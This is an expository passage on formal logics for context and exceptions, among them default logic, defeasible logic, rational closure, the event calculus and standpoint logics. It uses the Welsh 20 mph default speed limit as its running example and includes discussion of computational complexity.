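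Dividing the UK into its four nations is enough for *q* alone, but not for "the limit on this street is 20 mph". That statement is true throughout some parts of England, but a database whose only places are nations contains none of those parts, so the fifth condition fails. As with Rescher and Garson's axiom, the remedy is to divide further, down to single streets.

Because of the fifth condition, Hayes's result also doesn't cover statements that are meaningless in a context, which Buvač and Mason allowed for. Suppose P, "this is a restricted road", has no truth value anywhere in France. Then ist(France, not P) fails, so wist(France, P) holds by definition. The condition then requires P to be true in some part of France, which contradicts the assumption.

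Hayes regards only the second condition as seriously controversial, because people hold contradictory beliefs and documents contradict themselves. He replies that recording such contradictions directly is risky, since classical logic can do nothing useful with them. He adds that beliefs and works of fiction lack the kind of parts that regions and periods have. Hayes concludes that there is no single useful idea of context. For places and times, the theorem suggests that ist is mostly a convenience, since one could write "at every place in the UK" instead. Labels are harder to replace when the context is somebody's views.

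### Standpoints and disputed borders

Lucía Gómez Álvarez and Sebastian Rudolph introduced *standpoint logic* in 2021 for sources that disagree or use words differently. A *standpoint* is a labelled point of view, such as that of a state or an agency. Each standpoint *s* has two operators:

- □ₛ*p*: according to *s*, it is certain that *p*
- ◇ₛ*p*: according to *s*, it is possible that *p*

A model contains a set of *precisifications*, each a consistent way of settling every statement. It assigns one or more of these to each standpoint. □ₛ*p* is true if *p* is true in all the precisifications assigned to *s*, and ◇ₛ*p* is true if *p* is true in at least one of them. This follows the same pattern as Hayes's points, but uses whole descriptions of the world instead of small regions.

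Aksai Chin is a high plateau that China controls and India claims. Let *b* be "Aksai Chin is part of India". A database that stores both *b* and "not *b*" contains a contradiction, from which classical logic derives every statement. Storing □*b* for India and □(not *b*) for China instead keeps the database consistent, because we can assign India a map on which *b* is true and China a map on which it is false. An atlas publisher who takes no side gets both maps, so ◇*b* and ◇(not *b*) are both true for the publisher. "China controls Aksai Chin" is true on both maps, so all three standpoints share it.

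One standpoint can also be a *sharpening* of another, meaning it inherits everything that is certain in the other. If the standpoint of India's national mapping agency sharpens that of the Indian state, □*b* carries over to the agency's standpoint without a separate entry. This works like a lifting rule with no exceptions. Later authors have added exceptions and operators for time.

Gómez Álvarez and Rudolph proved that checking a set of such statements for consistency is no harder in the worst case than in ordinary propositional logic. But the basic logic is too simple to express that one government misdescribes another's position. Each standpoint has the same precisifications whichever precisification one starts from, so "according to India, it is certain that according to China *p* is certain" reduces to "according to China, *p* is certain".

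The notation also does not distinguish a dispute from a difference in local law. Writing □*q* for Wales and □(not *q*) for England would give formulas of the same form as those for Aksai Chin. Whoever writes the formulas has to know that *b*, unlike *q*, is still in dispute even after the place is named.

### Where the list of contexts comes from

These theorems take the list of contexts or standpoints as given. McCarthy (1996), in *A Logical AI Approach to Context*, declined to define a context, comparing the question of what a context is to asking what a group element is. In algebra, anything can be an element of a group as long as the group obeys certain rules. Hirst (1997), in *Context as a Spurious Concept*, objected to leaving context undefined and assuming that the same formal theory of it can serve many different tasks. Hayes's six conditions support Hirst's objection, since they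 suit regions and periods much better than beliefs.

To make contexts practical in Cyc, Lenat's group listed more than 100 ways in which contexts differ and merged the most closely related until 12 remained, including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. A context is then a region in a 12-dimensional space, and someone entering a fact chooses a value for each dimension instead of searching through thousands of named contexts. Lenat accepted that there could always be more dimensions. Some speed limits, for example, depend on the type of vehicle, which is not one of the 12.

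McCarthy answered that a reasoner can always step outside the contexts it has used so far. A program that holds *p* without qualification can treat *p* as true in some outer context, name that context, and then drop one of its assumptions. The 2022 database needs this repair. But a program must first identify that assumption as doubtful, and for the database this requires somebody to read the Welsh Order. McCarthy called the question of when and how to step outside "entirely an open subject".

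Lenat suggested that a question that doesn't specify its context should be answered with a set of pairs, each containing a context and the answer that holds in it. "Who is president of the USA?" then has dozens of answers, one for each period. "What is the default speed limit on a lit street?" has the answers England, 30 mph; Wales, 20 mph; and so on for each country in the database. If the database's compilers left out Northern Ireland, the answer would not show that it was missing.

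## Logical theory: rules that admit exceptions

McCarthy's lifting rules need a logic in which a statement can count as normal until there is a reason to think otherwise. Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, does not allow this. Take three rules about speed limits, and assume that a street has only one limit at a time:

- The UK rule: a lit street normally has a 30 mph limit.
- The Welsh rule: a lit street in Wales normally has a 20 mph limit.
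- The order rule: a lit street in Wales with an order for 60 mph, such as the one ministers propose near Llanidloes, normally has a 60 mph limit.

### Why classical logic fails for "normally"

If we drop "normally", the UK rule becomes "every lit street has a 30 mph limit". A single lit street in Cardiff with a 20 mph limit contradicts it. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so we could then prove that the limit in Bristol is 90 mph.

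We could instead write the exceptions into the rule: "every lit street that is outside Wales, and has no speed limit order, and …, has a 30 mph limit". Nobody can finish this list, because governments keep making new exceptions. Even a finished list would be hard to use. To conclude that a lit street in Bristol has a 30 mph limit, we would have to prove that none of the exceptions applies, and a driver who knows only that the street has lamps can't do that.

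The underlying problem is that classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that new information never removes a conclusion already drawn. If the rules and "the street is lit" imply a limit of 30 mph, the same rules and "the street is lit and in Wales" imply it too. A person who learns that the street is in Wales gives up that conclusion but still accepts the rules and that the street is lit. Logics that allow this are *non-monotonic*.

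### Reiter's default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default has the form

α : β / γ

and means "if α is believed, and β is consistent with what is believed, conclude γ". In a *normal* default, β and γ are the same. The UK rule becomes "lit : 30 / 30", and the Welsh rule becomes "lit and Wales : 20 / 20".

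Because a default can apply only if nothing contradicts β, what we may conclude depends on what we can't conclude, which in turn depends on what we may conclude. Reiter handled this circle by guessing a complete set of beliefs *E* and then checking it. The check, as *Paraconsistent Reasoning via Quantified Boolean Formulas, I* writes it out, builds a series of sets:

- *E*₁ contains the hard facts.
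- *E*ₙ₊₁ contains everything that follows classically from *E*ₙ, plus γ for every default α : β / γ such that α is in *E*ₙ and "not β" is not in *E*.

If these sets together make up exactly *E*, then *E* is an *extension*, an acceptable set of beliefs.

For a lit street in Wales, one possible guess is that *E* contains "30". The UK default applies, since "lit" is a fact and "not 30" is not in *E*. A street with a limit of 30 cannot have a limit of 20, so *E* also contains "not 20", which blocks the Welsh default. The construction gives back the guess, so the guess is an extension. A guess containing "20" passes the same check, so there are two incompatible extensions, and nothing in the logic favours the Welsh one.

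Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found the same pattern in "typically Canadians are native English speakers" and "typically Quebecois are not". Their remedy is to write the exception into the consistency check. The UK default becomes

lit : 30 and not Wales / 30

which no longer applies to a street known to be in Wales, so only the extension with "20" remains. This differs from the classical list of exceptions because nobody has to prove that the street is outside Wales. If the country is unknown, the default still gives 30.

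Reiter had claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal, but he and Criscuolo withdrew the claim. A theory made up of normal defaults always has an extension, and adding another normal default never destroys the conclusions of an existing extension. Writing exceptions into the consistency check removes both guarantees. The remedy also requires whoever adds the order rule to edit the Welsh default.

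In other conflicts neither default should win. Reiter and Criscuolo give the example of someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican, where Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. To avoid assuming anything about this person's pacifism, they add each group as an exception in the other default's consistency check, so neither default applies. The Welsh guidance on exceptions gives a similar case if we reduce it to two bare defaults: main roads away from town centres may have 30 mph limits, and roads within 100 metres' walk of a school should stay at 20. A main road that passes a rural school then has one extension for each default. Instead of editing the defaults, we can keep both extensions and choose how to reason from them. A *cautious* reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, here that the limit should be no more than 30, while a *brave* reasoner accepts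 anything in at least one.

Reiter and Criscuolo also distinguish "typically" from "most". Even if most voters prefer Carter, it would be odd to assume that a voter named Maureen does. Legal defaults have even less to do with what is true in most cases, as the many 20 mph streets in Greenwich show.

### Nute's defeasible logic

The philosopher Donald Nute developed a logic in which an explicit ranking of rules settles conflicts. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, give the now standard version. Besides facts, it has four ingredients:

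- *strict rules* (→), which have no exceptions;
- *defeasible rules* (⇒), which support a conclusion unless contrary evidence stops them;
- *defeaters* (⇝), which can block a conclusion but never support one;
- a *superiority relation* (>), which ranks conflicting rules.

Rules conflict only if one concludes a statement and the other its negation, so the Welsh rule needs a part that concludes "not 30". Take a lit street in Cardiff, with these rules:

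- *s*: Cardiff → Wales
- *r*₁: lit ⇒ 30
- *r*₂: lit, Wales ⇒ not 30
- *d*: order ⇝ 30
- *r*₂ > *r*₁

We include the defeater *d* because a street with its own speed limit order could have any limit, including 30. If we know only that an order exists, we should stop concluding "not 30", but we have no reason to conclude "30".

Each line of a proof carries a tag. +Δ means "definitely provable", from facts and strict rules alone, and +∂ means "defeasibly provable". −Δ and −∂ mean that we have shown the statement not to be provable in that way. We may write +∂*q* if we already have +Δ*q*, or if three conditions hold:

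1. Some strict or defeasible rule for *q* has all its premises defeasibly proved.
2. "Not *q*" is not definitely provable.
3. Every rule for "not *q*", defeaters included, either has a premise that is not defeasibly provable or ranks below an applicable strict or defeasible rule for *q*.

The proof that the limit is not 30 then runs as follows:

1. +Δ lit (a fact)
2. +Δ Cardiff (a fact)
3. +Δ Wales (from line 2 by *s*)
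4. +∂ lit (from line 1)
5. +∂ Wales (from line 3)
6. −Δ 30 ("30" is not a fact, and no strict rule concludes it)
7. −Δ order ("order" is not a fact, and no strict rule concludes it)
8. −∂ order (from line 7, since no rule of any kind concludes "order")
9. +∂ not 30 (*r*₂ applies by lines 4 and 5, line 6 meets the second condition, *r*₂ outranks *r*₁, and line 8 disarms *d*)

A further rule, "lit, Wales ⇒ 20", with a matching defeater, gives the figure of 20 in the same way.

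Line 8 means only that an order can't be derived from these facts and rules. If the council made an order last week and nobody has entered it, the proof still holds. Once somebody adds "order" as a fact, *d* applies and no rule outranks it, so "not 30" is no longer provable. "30" isn't provable either, because *r*₂ still opposes *r*₁ and a defeater cannot support a conclusion. If we then learn that the order is for 60 mph, we can add the order rule and rank it above the Welsh one. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) uses defeasible logic for legal reasoning and notes that the logic can represent exceptions to exceptions, exceptions to those, and so on.

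If neither of two conflicting rules outranks the other, neither conclusion follows. This avoids multiple extensions but can lose information. On the road past the rural school, we can prove neither "30" nor "20", so we cannot use them to prove "no more than 30", although it holds either way. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) reports Henry Prakken and Gerard Vreeswijk's 1999 objection that the logic sometimes yields fewer conclusions than it should.

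### What follows in the most normal situations

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, began from a different question: which general patterns should any sensible non-monotonic reasoning obey? They write α |~ β for "if α, normally β". A *preferential model* is a set of possible situations, some more normal than others, and α |~ β is true in it if β holds in all the most normal situations in which α holds. One model of the three speed limit rules has three levels:

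- Most normal: a lit street in England with no order and a limit of 30.
- Less normal: a lit street in Wales with no order and a limit of 20.
- Least normal: a lit street in Wales with an order and a limit of 60.

All three rules are true in this model. The most normal lit street has a limit of 30, the most normal lit street in Wales has a limit of 20, and the one with the order has a limit of 60.

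The rules also have the unstated consequence that lit streets are normally not in Wales. Suppose one of the most normal lit streets were Welsh. It would then also be among the most normal lit streets in Wales, so its limit would have to be both 30 and 20. Anyone who accepts both the UK rule and the Welsh one must therefore assume that a lit street in an unnamed place is outside Wales.

Kraus and colleagues proved that preferential models correspond exactly to a short list of inference rules, which they call system **P**. The most distinctive is *cautious monotonicity*:

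from α |~ β and α |~ γ, infer α and β |~ γ

Learning something we already expected should not change our other conclusions. For example, lit streets normally have a limit of 30 and are normally outside Wales, so lit streets outside Wales normally have a limit of 30. Reiter's logic does not always satisfy this principle, even when all the defaults are normal.

System **P** is very weak. It does not let us conclude that a lit street with trees has a limit of 30, because in some models of the rules trees make a street unusual. *Rational monotonicity* fills this gap:

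from α |~ γ, and the absence of α |~ not β, infer α and β |~ γ

When we learn a new fact, we keep a conclusion unless we expected that fact to be false. We have no reason to expect a lit street to have no trees, so learning that it has trees leaves the limit at 30. We did expect the street to be outside Wales, so learning that it is in Wales can overturn the conclusion.

Lehmann and Magidor proved in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that a relation obeys both principles, along with the rest of system **P**, exactly when it comes from a model whose situations fall into ranks. They also gave a procedure, *rational closure*, for extracting one such relation from a finite list of rules. We read each rule as a plain "if … then" and check whether the rules together contradict the description of the street. If they do, we discard every rule whose condition is consistent with all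 the remaining rules, and check again.

We can resolve conflicts between these rules without anyone having to rank them. For a lit street in Wales with trees, the three rules give both 30 and 20, a contradiction. All three are consistent with "lit" alone, so we discard the UK rule. The remaining rules are consistent with the full description, and the Welsh rule gives 20. If the street also has the order for 60 mph, the Welsh and order rules contradict each other, so we discard the Welsh rule too and get 60.

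This method can discard too many rules. Suppose we add a rule that the council is normally the traffic authority for a lit street. For a street in Wales, we discard this rule along with the UK rule, so we can conclude nothing about who is responsible for the street. Lehmann and Magidor accept this result. In their example, most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. They would draw no conclusion about Jon's hair. If most short Swedes are blond, somebody can easily add that rule, but a language that contains only "if …, normally …" has no way to remove an unwanted inference. This defence is weaker for England and Wales, because they share a statute and a difference in one figure is a poor reason to doubt everything else. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes rational closure as the basic form of inference from such rules but not the only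 acceptable one.

### Rebutting and undercutting

In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways of defeating an inference. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If something looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that it is under red light undercuts the inference, but it is no reason to think the thing is *not* red, since red things look red in red light too.

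Suppose someone reasons, "English law sets 30 mph for lit streets, so the limit on this street is 30." Learning that the street is in Wales undercuts the inference, because English law does not determine the limit there. That alone is no reason to think the limit is not 30, which was also the Welsh default until September 2023. A 20 mph sign or the Welsh Order rebuts the conclusion. Someone who knows only that the street is in Wales should say they don't know the limit, while someone who also knows the Order can answer "20".

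The formal systems capture this to different degrees. Reiter and Criscuolo's revised UK default works like an undercutter, because being in Wales blocks that default but does not affect other reasons for "30". Nute's defeaters are less selective. The defeater "Wales ⇝ not 30" would block every unranked argument for 30, including one based on a 30 mph sign the driver has just passed.

### Where priorities come from

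In Nute's logic, someone has to decide that *r*₂ outranks *r*₁. Kraus and colleagues raise the same problem with circumscription, McCarthy's method of assuming as few abnormalities as possible. They found no standard procedure for setting its priorities. If the person writing the rules chooses the ranking to get the right answers, the logic explains little about why those answers are right.

One reply is to compute the ranking from the rules, as rational closure does. Lehmann and Magidor argue that this spares rule writers the expert work that other systems require. Nute built a preference for more specific rules into his proof system, but *On resolving conflicts between arguments* objects that adding any other kind of preference then means rewriting the proof rules. Another reply is that in law the priorities are facts. Under the Act, a speed limit order displaces the default, so a programmer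 who ranks the order rule higher is recording the law.

### Whether the more specific rule should win

*On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) gives a general formal account of preferring the most specific knowledge, and the Welsh rule fits it well. But specificity doesn't settle the conflict between the main road and the school, since neither kind of road includes the other. Preferring the more specific rule can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a government short of fuel caps every road at 50 mph. The cap is more general than the order for 60 mph near Llanidloes, yet drivers there must obey the cap. In defeasible logic we can rank the cap above the order. Rational closure gives 60 unless we add a more specific rule for that road during the shortage, and we would need another such rule for every other road with a limit above 50.

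Pollock doubted that specificity is a separate principle. If we estimate something from statistics about a broad group, learning different figures for a narrower group undercuts the estimate. He thought every convincing example in the literature came from a few kinds of reasoning that call for using all the relevant evidence, and he credits Nute with pointing out that some legal reasoning is among them. On this view, the Welsh rule takes precedence because Parliament gave Welsh ministers the power to change the figure, and the rule's narrower scope is only a sign of that power.

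### The cost of computation

A theory with *n* defaults can have anywhere from 0 to 2ⁿ extensions, as *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) notes. Ten separate roads like the one past the rural school would already produce 1,024. Georg Gottlob and Jonathan Stillman showed independently in 1992 that deciding whether a statement is in some extension, or in all of them, is presumably harder than any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. (The technical terms are Σ₂ᵖ-complete and Π₂ᵖ-complete.)

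Having no extensions can be worse than having many. In Pollock's example, Robert reports that the elephant beside him looks pink, but he becomes unreliable near pink elephants. If we believe him, we have a reason to doubt his report, and if we don't, we lose that reason. Default logic then has no extension, so this one argument leaves us without usable conclusions, even about unrelated matters.

The other two approaches need less computation. For *n* rules, rational closure needs at most about *n*² checks of whether a set of ordinary formulas is consistent, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time when the rules have a simple "if these facts, then that fact" form. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that the time defeasible logic needs grows in proportion to the size of the theory. Antoniou and colleagues mention a program that answers questions from hundreds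 of thousands of defeasible rules. Defeasible logic is fast partly because it doesn't explore the alternatives in a conflict, which is also why it fails to conclude "no more than 30" on the road past the school.

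## Logical theory: exceptions that depend on place and date

The three speed limit rules in the last section give 20 mph for a street in Cardiff in 2010. The limit was 30 mph then, but the rules have no dates, so the Welsh rule overrides the UK rule in every year. Adding dates is easy, but it is harder to decide what a program may conclude about a day for which it has no record.

### The frame problem

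McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem* in 1969. Suppose a program has a full description of Welsh road law on 16 September 2023, along with the rule "when the Order takes effect, the default becomes 20 mph". Classical logic lets it work out the default for the next day and almost nothing else. It can't conclude that speed limits are still in miles per hour, or that the 200-yard test still applies, because its premises don't rule out that the Order changed those too. We could add an axiom for each fact that each kind of event doesn't change, but 100 kinds of event and 1,000 facts would need up to 100,000 axioms.

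Non-monotonic logic seemed to offer a much shorter solution: facts normally persist. Each failure to persist counts as an abnormality, and the program assumes as few abnormalities as it can. In "Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection" (1987), Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University showed that this natural formalisation gives an unwanted answer. In their example, the *Yale shooting problem*, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. Firing a loaded gun kills its target, so we expect the man to die. But the axioms allow two outcomes:

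- The gun stays loaded during the wait, and the man stops being alive when it goes off.
- The gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and the man stays alive.

In each outcome one fact fails to persist after the loading, so the logic has no reason to prefer the first.

The Welsh change has the same structure. Ministers made the Order, fourteen months passed, and the starting date arrived. If the Order still stood on that date, the default speed limit fell from 30 mph to 20 mph. The logic also allows the Order to lapse for no reason during the fourteen months, leaving the default at 30 mph.

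Yoav Shoham and others proposed postponing abnormalities for as long as possible. The Order then stays in force during the wait, and the default changes on schedule. Henry Kautz showed that this method fails when we reason backwards in time. His example was an owner who returns to find a parked car gone. Similarly, suppose a program is given only that the Welsh default was 30 mph on 1 January 2023 and 20 mph on 1 January 2024. Postponing the change for as long as possible makes it conclude that the default changed at the very end of 2023, although the evidence fits any date in between.

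### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot's *event calculus* (1986) makes persistence depend on a list of dated events. In a simple version, a fact *f* holds at time *t* if

1. some event happened at an earlier time *t*₁,
2. that event initiates *f*, and
3. the list contains no event between *t*₁ and *t* that terminates *f*.

For Wales, two events are enough:

- In 1984, the Road Traffic Regulation Act takes effect. This initiates "the default is 30 mph".
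- On 17 September 2023, the Order takes effect. This terminates "the default is 30 mph" and initiates "the default is 20 mph".

For a collision in June 2023, the program finds that the Act initiated the 30 mph default and that no event had ended it by then, so it returns 30. For 1 March 2024, it finds that the Order had ended the 30 mph default and initiated the 20 mph one, which no event had ended by then, so it returns 20. The 200-yard test holds on both dates because no event on the list ends it. The Yale problem doesn't arise, since a fact can end only through an event on the list and waiting is not one of them.

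If someone enters the Order under the day ministers made it, the program will give the wrong speed limit for fourteen months. Under condition 1, a fact starts just *after* its event, so if the program counts time in whole days, the Order has to be listed under 16 September. Otherwise the program will give 30 mph for the 17th.

Answering a question takes little computation, because the program only has to search the list. But the answer is reliable only if the list is complete. If ministers abolish the default and nobody enters the event, the program will go on answering 20 mph. It also treats a fact from 1984 as just as current as one from last week. Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa proposed in 1989 that the probability that a fact still holds should decline over time, at a rate that depends on the kind of fact. Varying the rate makes sense for law too, since governments revise tax thresholds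 far more often than units of speed.

### Repeal, annulment and temporary exceptions

Repealing a rule ends it for the future, while annulling it also removes its past effects. Take a lit street in Cardiff where the Order set the limit at 20 mph in 2024. If ministers repeal the Order in 2027, the limit in 2024 will still have been 20 mph. If a court annuls it in 2027 instead, the limit in 2024 was 20 mph under the law as it stood then, but 30 mph under the law as it stands after the judgment. To distinguish repeal from annulment, a logic needs both the date a question is about and the date from which we view the law. MacFarlane's theory similarly separates two dates, letting the truth of a prediction depend on when someone assesses it.

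Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues added two kinds of date to Nute's defeasible logic, in work that includes "Changing Legal Systems: Legal Abrogations and Annulments in Defeasible Logic" (2010). In this *temporal defeasible logic*, each statement carries the date on which it holds, and each rule can carry the date on which it belongs to the law. A rule's conclusion can be *transient*, holding only on its own date, or *persistent*, carrying over from day to day until an opposing rule stops it. For example, closing a street for a race has a transient effect, while a speed limit order has a persistent one. The logic uses essentially Nute's test for whether an opposing rule stops a conclusion, so the same proof method handles both exceptions and changes in the law. Governatori and Rotolo also gave an algorithm that finds every conclusion in polynomial time.

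Governments may also suspend a rule for a while without ending it. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which computer scientists use to check how programs behave over time, treats time as an endless series of steps and has operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". If the Welsh government lowers the default speed limit for one week because of a fuel shortage, "the default is always 20 mph" is false. *Defeasible Linear Temporal Logic*, by Chafik, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2023), ranks the steps by how normal they are and adds a weaker operator, roughly "always, at normal times", with which the statement can still be true. Chafik and colleagues had already proved that, for part of the language, an algorithm can decide whether a formula is consistent.

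Leisegang, Meyer and Varzinczak (2026) note in *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* that work on defeasible LTL has concentrated on monotonic entailment, where a conclusion must hold in every model of the premises. Under monotonic entailment, "at normal times the default is always 20 mph" doesn't entail that the default will be 20 mph next Tuesday, because next Tuesday is abnormal in some models.

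*Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (2024) ranks situations separately at each time step, so what is typical can change. For example, a typical lit street in Wales can have a limit of 30 mph before the Order and 20 mph after it. Statements and rules can also be true to a degree. In one example, the rule "anyone who will eventually be a typical loan recipient lives in town and is young" has to be true as a whole to a degree above 0.8.

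### Inheriting rules from a larger region

The most developed system for places is the *contextualized knowledge repository*. *Knowledge Propagation in Contextualized Knowledge Repositories* (2014) describes its two layers. The upper layer lists the contexts and identifies each by dimensions such as time, location and topic. The lower layer contains the statements that belong to each context.

A general axiom in such a repository can have exceptions, but only *justifiable* ones. *Reasoning on DL-LiteR with Defeasibility in ASP* (Bozzato, Eiter and Serafini, 2021) gives the example "in general, concerts are expensive". A program may ignore this axiom for a concert only if it can prove facts that contradict it, namely that the event is a concert and is not expensive. If the price is unknown, the axiom applies.

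Narrower contexts inherit the axioms of broader ones. Suppose the UK contains Wales, Wales contains the town of Llanidloes, and no street can have two limits:

- UK: a lit street normally has a 30 mph limit.
- UK: the council is normally the traffic authority for a lit street.
- Wales: a lit street normally has a 20 mph limit.
- Llanidloes: the main street is lit.

Llanidloes inherits all three axioms, and the two about limits conflict. The program can resolve the conflict in either of two ways:

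1. It makes the main street an exception to the UK limit axiom. To justify this, it must prove that the street is lit and that its limit is not 30 mph. The Welsh axiom gives 20, so it can.
2. It makes the main street an exception to the Welsh axiom. To justify this, it must prove that the street is lit and that its limit is not 20 mph. The UK axiom gives 30, so it can do this too.

These are like the two extensions in Reiter's logic. But the repository also has a preference for making exceptions to axioms from broader contexts, which selects the first option and gives a limit of 20 mph. This ranking follows from Wales being part of the UK, so nobody has to rank the rules by hand. The exception covers only one axiom and one street, so the rule that makes the council the traffic authority still applies there. Rational closure would have discarded that rule along with the UK limit.

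If ministers make the proposed 60 mph order for the bypass, we can add "the bypass is lit" and "the limit on the bypass is 60 mph" to the Llanidloes context. These facts contradict both limit axioms, so the bypass becomes an exception to both, while the main street stays at 20 mph. If we know that the bypass has an order but not what limit it sets, we can't prove that the limit isn't 20 mph, so the program still returns 20 mph. Nute's logic handles this case better because a defeater can block a conclusion without proving it false.

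A statement follows in a context if it is true there in every preferred model. Bozzato, Serafini and Eiter (2018) examine how hard this is to decide in *Reasoning with Justifiable Exceptions in Contextual Hierarchies (Appendix)*. With two levels of context, every inherited axiom comes from the same place, so there is no choice between overriding a broader axiom and a narrower one. The problem is then coNP-complete, so a "no" answer is quick to check given a suitable counterexample. With three levels, it can be Π₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as deciding whether a statement is in all of Reiter's extensions.

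### Ordering contexts by region and by date

*Reasoning on Multi-Relational Contextual Hierarchies via Answer Set Programming with Algebraic Measures* (Bozzato, Eiter and Kiesel, 2021) allows several orderings of contexts at once. Each general axiom is labelled with the ordering along which it allows exceptions. In the paper's example, a company has worldwide, branch and local contexts for each year from 2019 to 2021. In 2019, a worldwide rule assigns supervisors to electronics by default, and a branch rule assigns them to on-site work. In 2020, new branch rules assign them to robotics and remote work, and there are no new rules in 2021.

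The conclusions for a local supervisor are electronics and on-site work in 2019, then robotics and remote work in 2020 and 2021. Those for 2021 are inherited, because each year's context inherits from earlier ones as a branch inherits from the whole company. This example has eight justified ways to place the exceptions, and the preferences select one.

The two orderings can also conflict. Suppose again that there is a fuel-saving cap of 50 mph, but that it comes in 2028, a year after ministers make the 60 mph order for the bypass. We label the order as allowing exceptions over time and the cap as allowing exceptions by region, so either can be overridden. The logic compares models one ordering at a time, in a sequence that the database's author chooses. If time comes first, the logic avoids exceptions over time and the limit stays at 60 mph, but if region comes first, the cap applies.

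Neither sequence is right for every law. Courts commonly presume that a new general law leaves an older special one in place, but the new law can provide otherwise, and an emergency cap probably would. We could write the cap as a strict rule, which would resolve the conflict, but we would have to read the law to know whether to do that.

According to Bozzato and colleagues, adding more orderings leaves the problem Π₂ᵖ-complete. Their prototype can use an existing solver as long as contexts don't refer to each other's contents in certain ways. When they do, preferences between models can become circular, with one model preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

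### Standpoints with dates

Standpoint logic labels a statement with the state or agency that holds it. *Standpoint Linear Temporal Logic* (Gigante, Gómez Álvarez and Lyon, 2023) combines it with linear temporal logic (LTL) by making each precisification a whole timeline. "According to *s*, it is certain that *p*" is true at a step if *p* is true at that step on every timeline assigned to *s*.

Their example is the regulation of medical devices. Germany and Italy agree that a device that is safe according to testing never malfunctions. Germany considers a device safe only if it is safe according to testing, while Italy also accepts one that is comparable to such a device. It is therefore consistent to say that a device is safe from some standpoint without being safe according to testing, but not that this holds from every standpoint, because Germany's rule excludes it.

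A standpoint in this logic always keeps the same set of timelines, so it cannot be a sharpening of another standpoint for only a limited period. For example, British product rules largely followed those of the European Union until the end of 2020, but we can't express this by making the British standpoint a sharpening of the EU's until that date. We would have to state each shared rule with its dates.

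Checking a standpoint LTL formula for consistency is ExpSpace-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Demri and Wałęga (2024) proved this in *Computational Complexity of Standpoint LTL* by translating formulas in both directions between standpoint LTL and an older logic whose complexity was known. Gigante and colleagues had reported that the problem was PSpace-complete, and so no harder than in LTL alone. Demri and Wałęga also found that it stays within PSpace for formulas in which no temporal operator appears inside a standpoint operator. These include "it will always be the case that, according to Wales, the default is 20 mph" but not "according to Wales, the default will always be 20 mph" or the shared German and Italian rule about malfunctions.

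### Standpoints with exceptions

Standpoint LTL has no defeasible rules, and the defeasible standpoint logics of 2024 to 2026 have no operators for time. *Towards Propositional KLM-Style Defeasible Standpoint Logics* (Leisegang, Meyer and Rudolph, 2024) introduced the first of these, in which a standpoint can hold rules of the form "if …, normally …". The paper's example is a nineteenth-century American court case about whether tomatoes were vegetables, which were taxed on import, or fruits, which were exempt. In botany, all tomatoes are fruits, but in cooking, tomatoes are normally savoury, savoury crops are vegetables, and vegetables are normally not fruits. The court adopted the culinary standpoint, so tomatoes were taxable.

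To compute what follows for a standpoint, a program collects the standpoint's own and inherited rules, then applies a method such as rational closure. Leisegang, Meyer and Rudolph (2026), in *Standpoint Logics with Defeasible Beliefs*, prove that adding standpoints doesn't change the problem's complexity class, either for rational closure or for the weaker monotonic form of entailment, which is coNP-complete. Rational closure lets us conclude that, from the culinary standpoint, tomatoes are normally not fruits, but the monotonic form doesn't.

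The 2026 version also assumes that no standpoints exist beyond those named in the database. If a database contains only England and Scotland, and a lit street normally has a 30 mph limit according to both, it follows in the logic that this is the rule from every standpoint, which is wrong for Wales. The paper's proposed remedy is to add a placeholder for unnamed standpoints whose views are unknown.

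A second logic places the exceptions in the relation between standpoints. In *Extending Defeasibility for Propositional Standpoint Logics*, Leisegang, Meyer and Varzinczak (2025) let one standpoint be *typically* a sharpening of another. They show that monotonic entailment for this logic can be checked in PSpace, but it lets hardly anything carry over from one standpoint to the other. If physicists typically accept Newton's laws and astronomy is typically a sharpening of physics, it doesn't follow that astronomers typically accept Newton's laws.

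In their 2026 paper, Leisegang and colleagues obtain that conclusion by treating the name of a standpoint as an ordinary statement. For speed limits, the translation gives four rules:

- UK |~ 30
- UK |~ council
- Wales |~ UK
- Wales |~ not 30

Rational closure treats Wales as an exception to the UK's views and discards both UK rules, so we again lose the conclusion that the council is in charge. The paper shows that *lexicographic closure*, an older refinement of rational closure, avoids this. Where rational closure ranks situations equally, lexicographic closure prefers those that break fewer rules. A Welsh street with a 20 mph limit and the council in charge breaks only the first rule, while the same street under a different authority breaks the first two, so we can conclude that the council is in charge. The worst-case complexity of lexicographic closure is somewhat higher than that of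 rational closure (Pᴺᴾ-complete), but again no higher than without standpoints.

*Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025), by Gorczyca and Straß, adds standpoints to a modal logic that can express default reasoning. The resulting logic records which standpoint each conclusion comes from, which an ordinary default theory does not. Gorczyca and Straß find that here too, using several standpoints does not increase the complexity.

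### Whether place behaves like time

Bozzato and colleagues treat both region and time as strict orderings of contexts, but inheritance is based on adjacency in time and on containment in space. A later year inherits from the year next to it, while a country inherits from a larger region that contains it.

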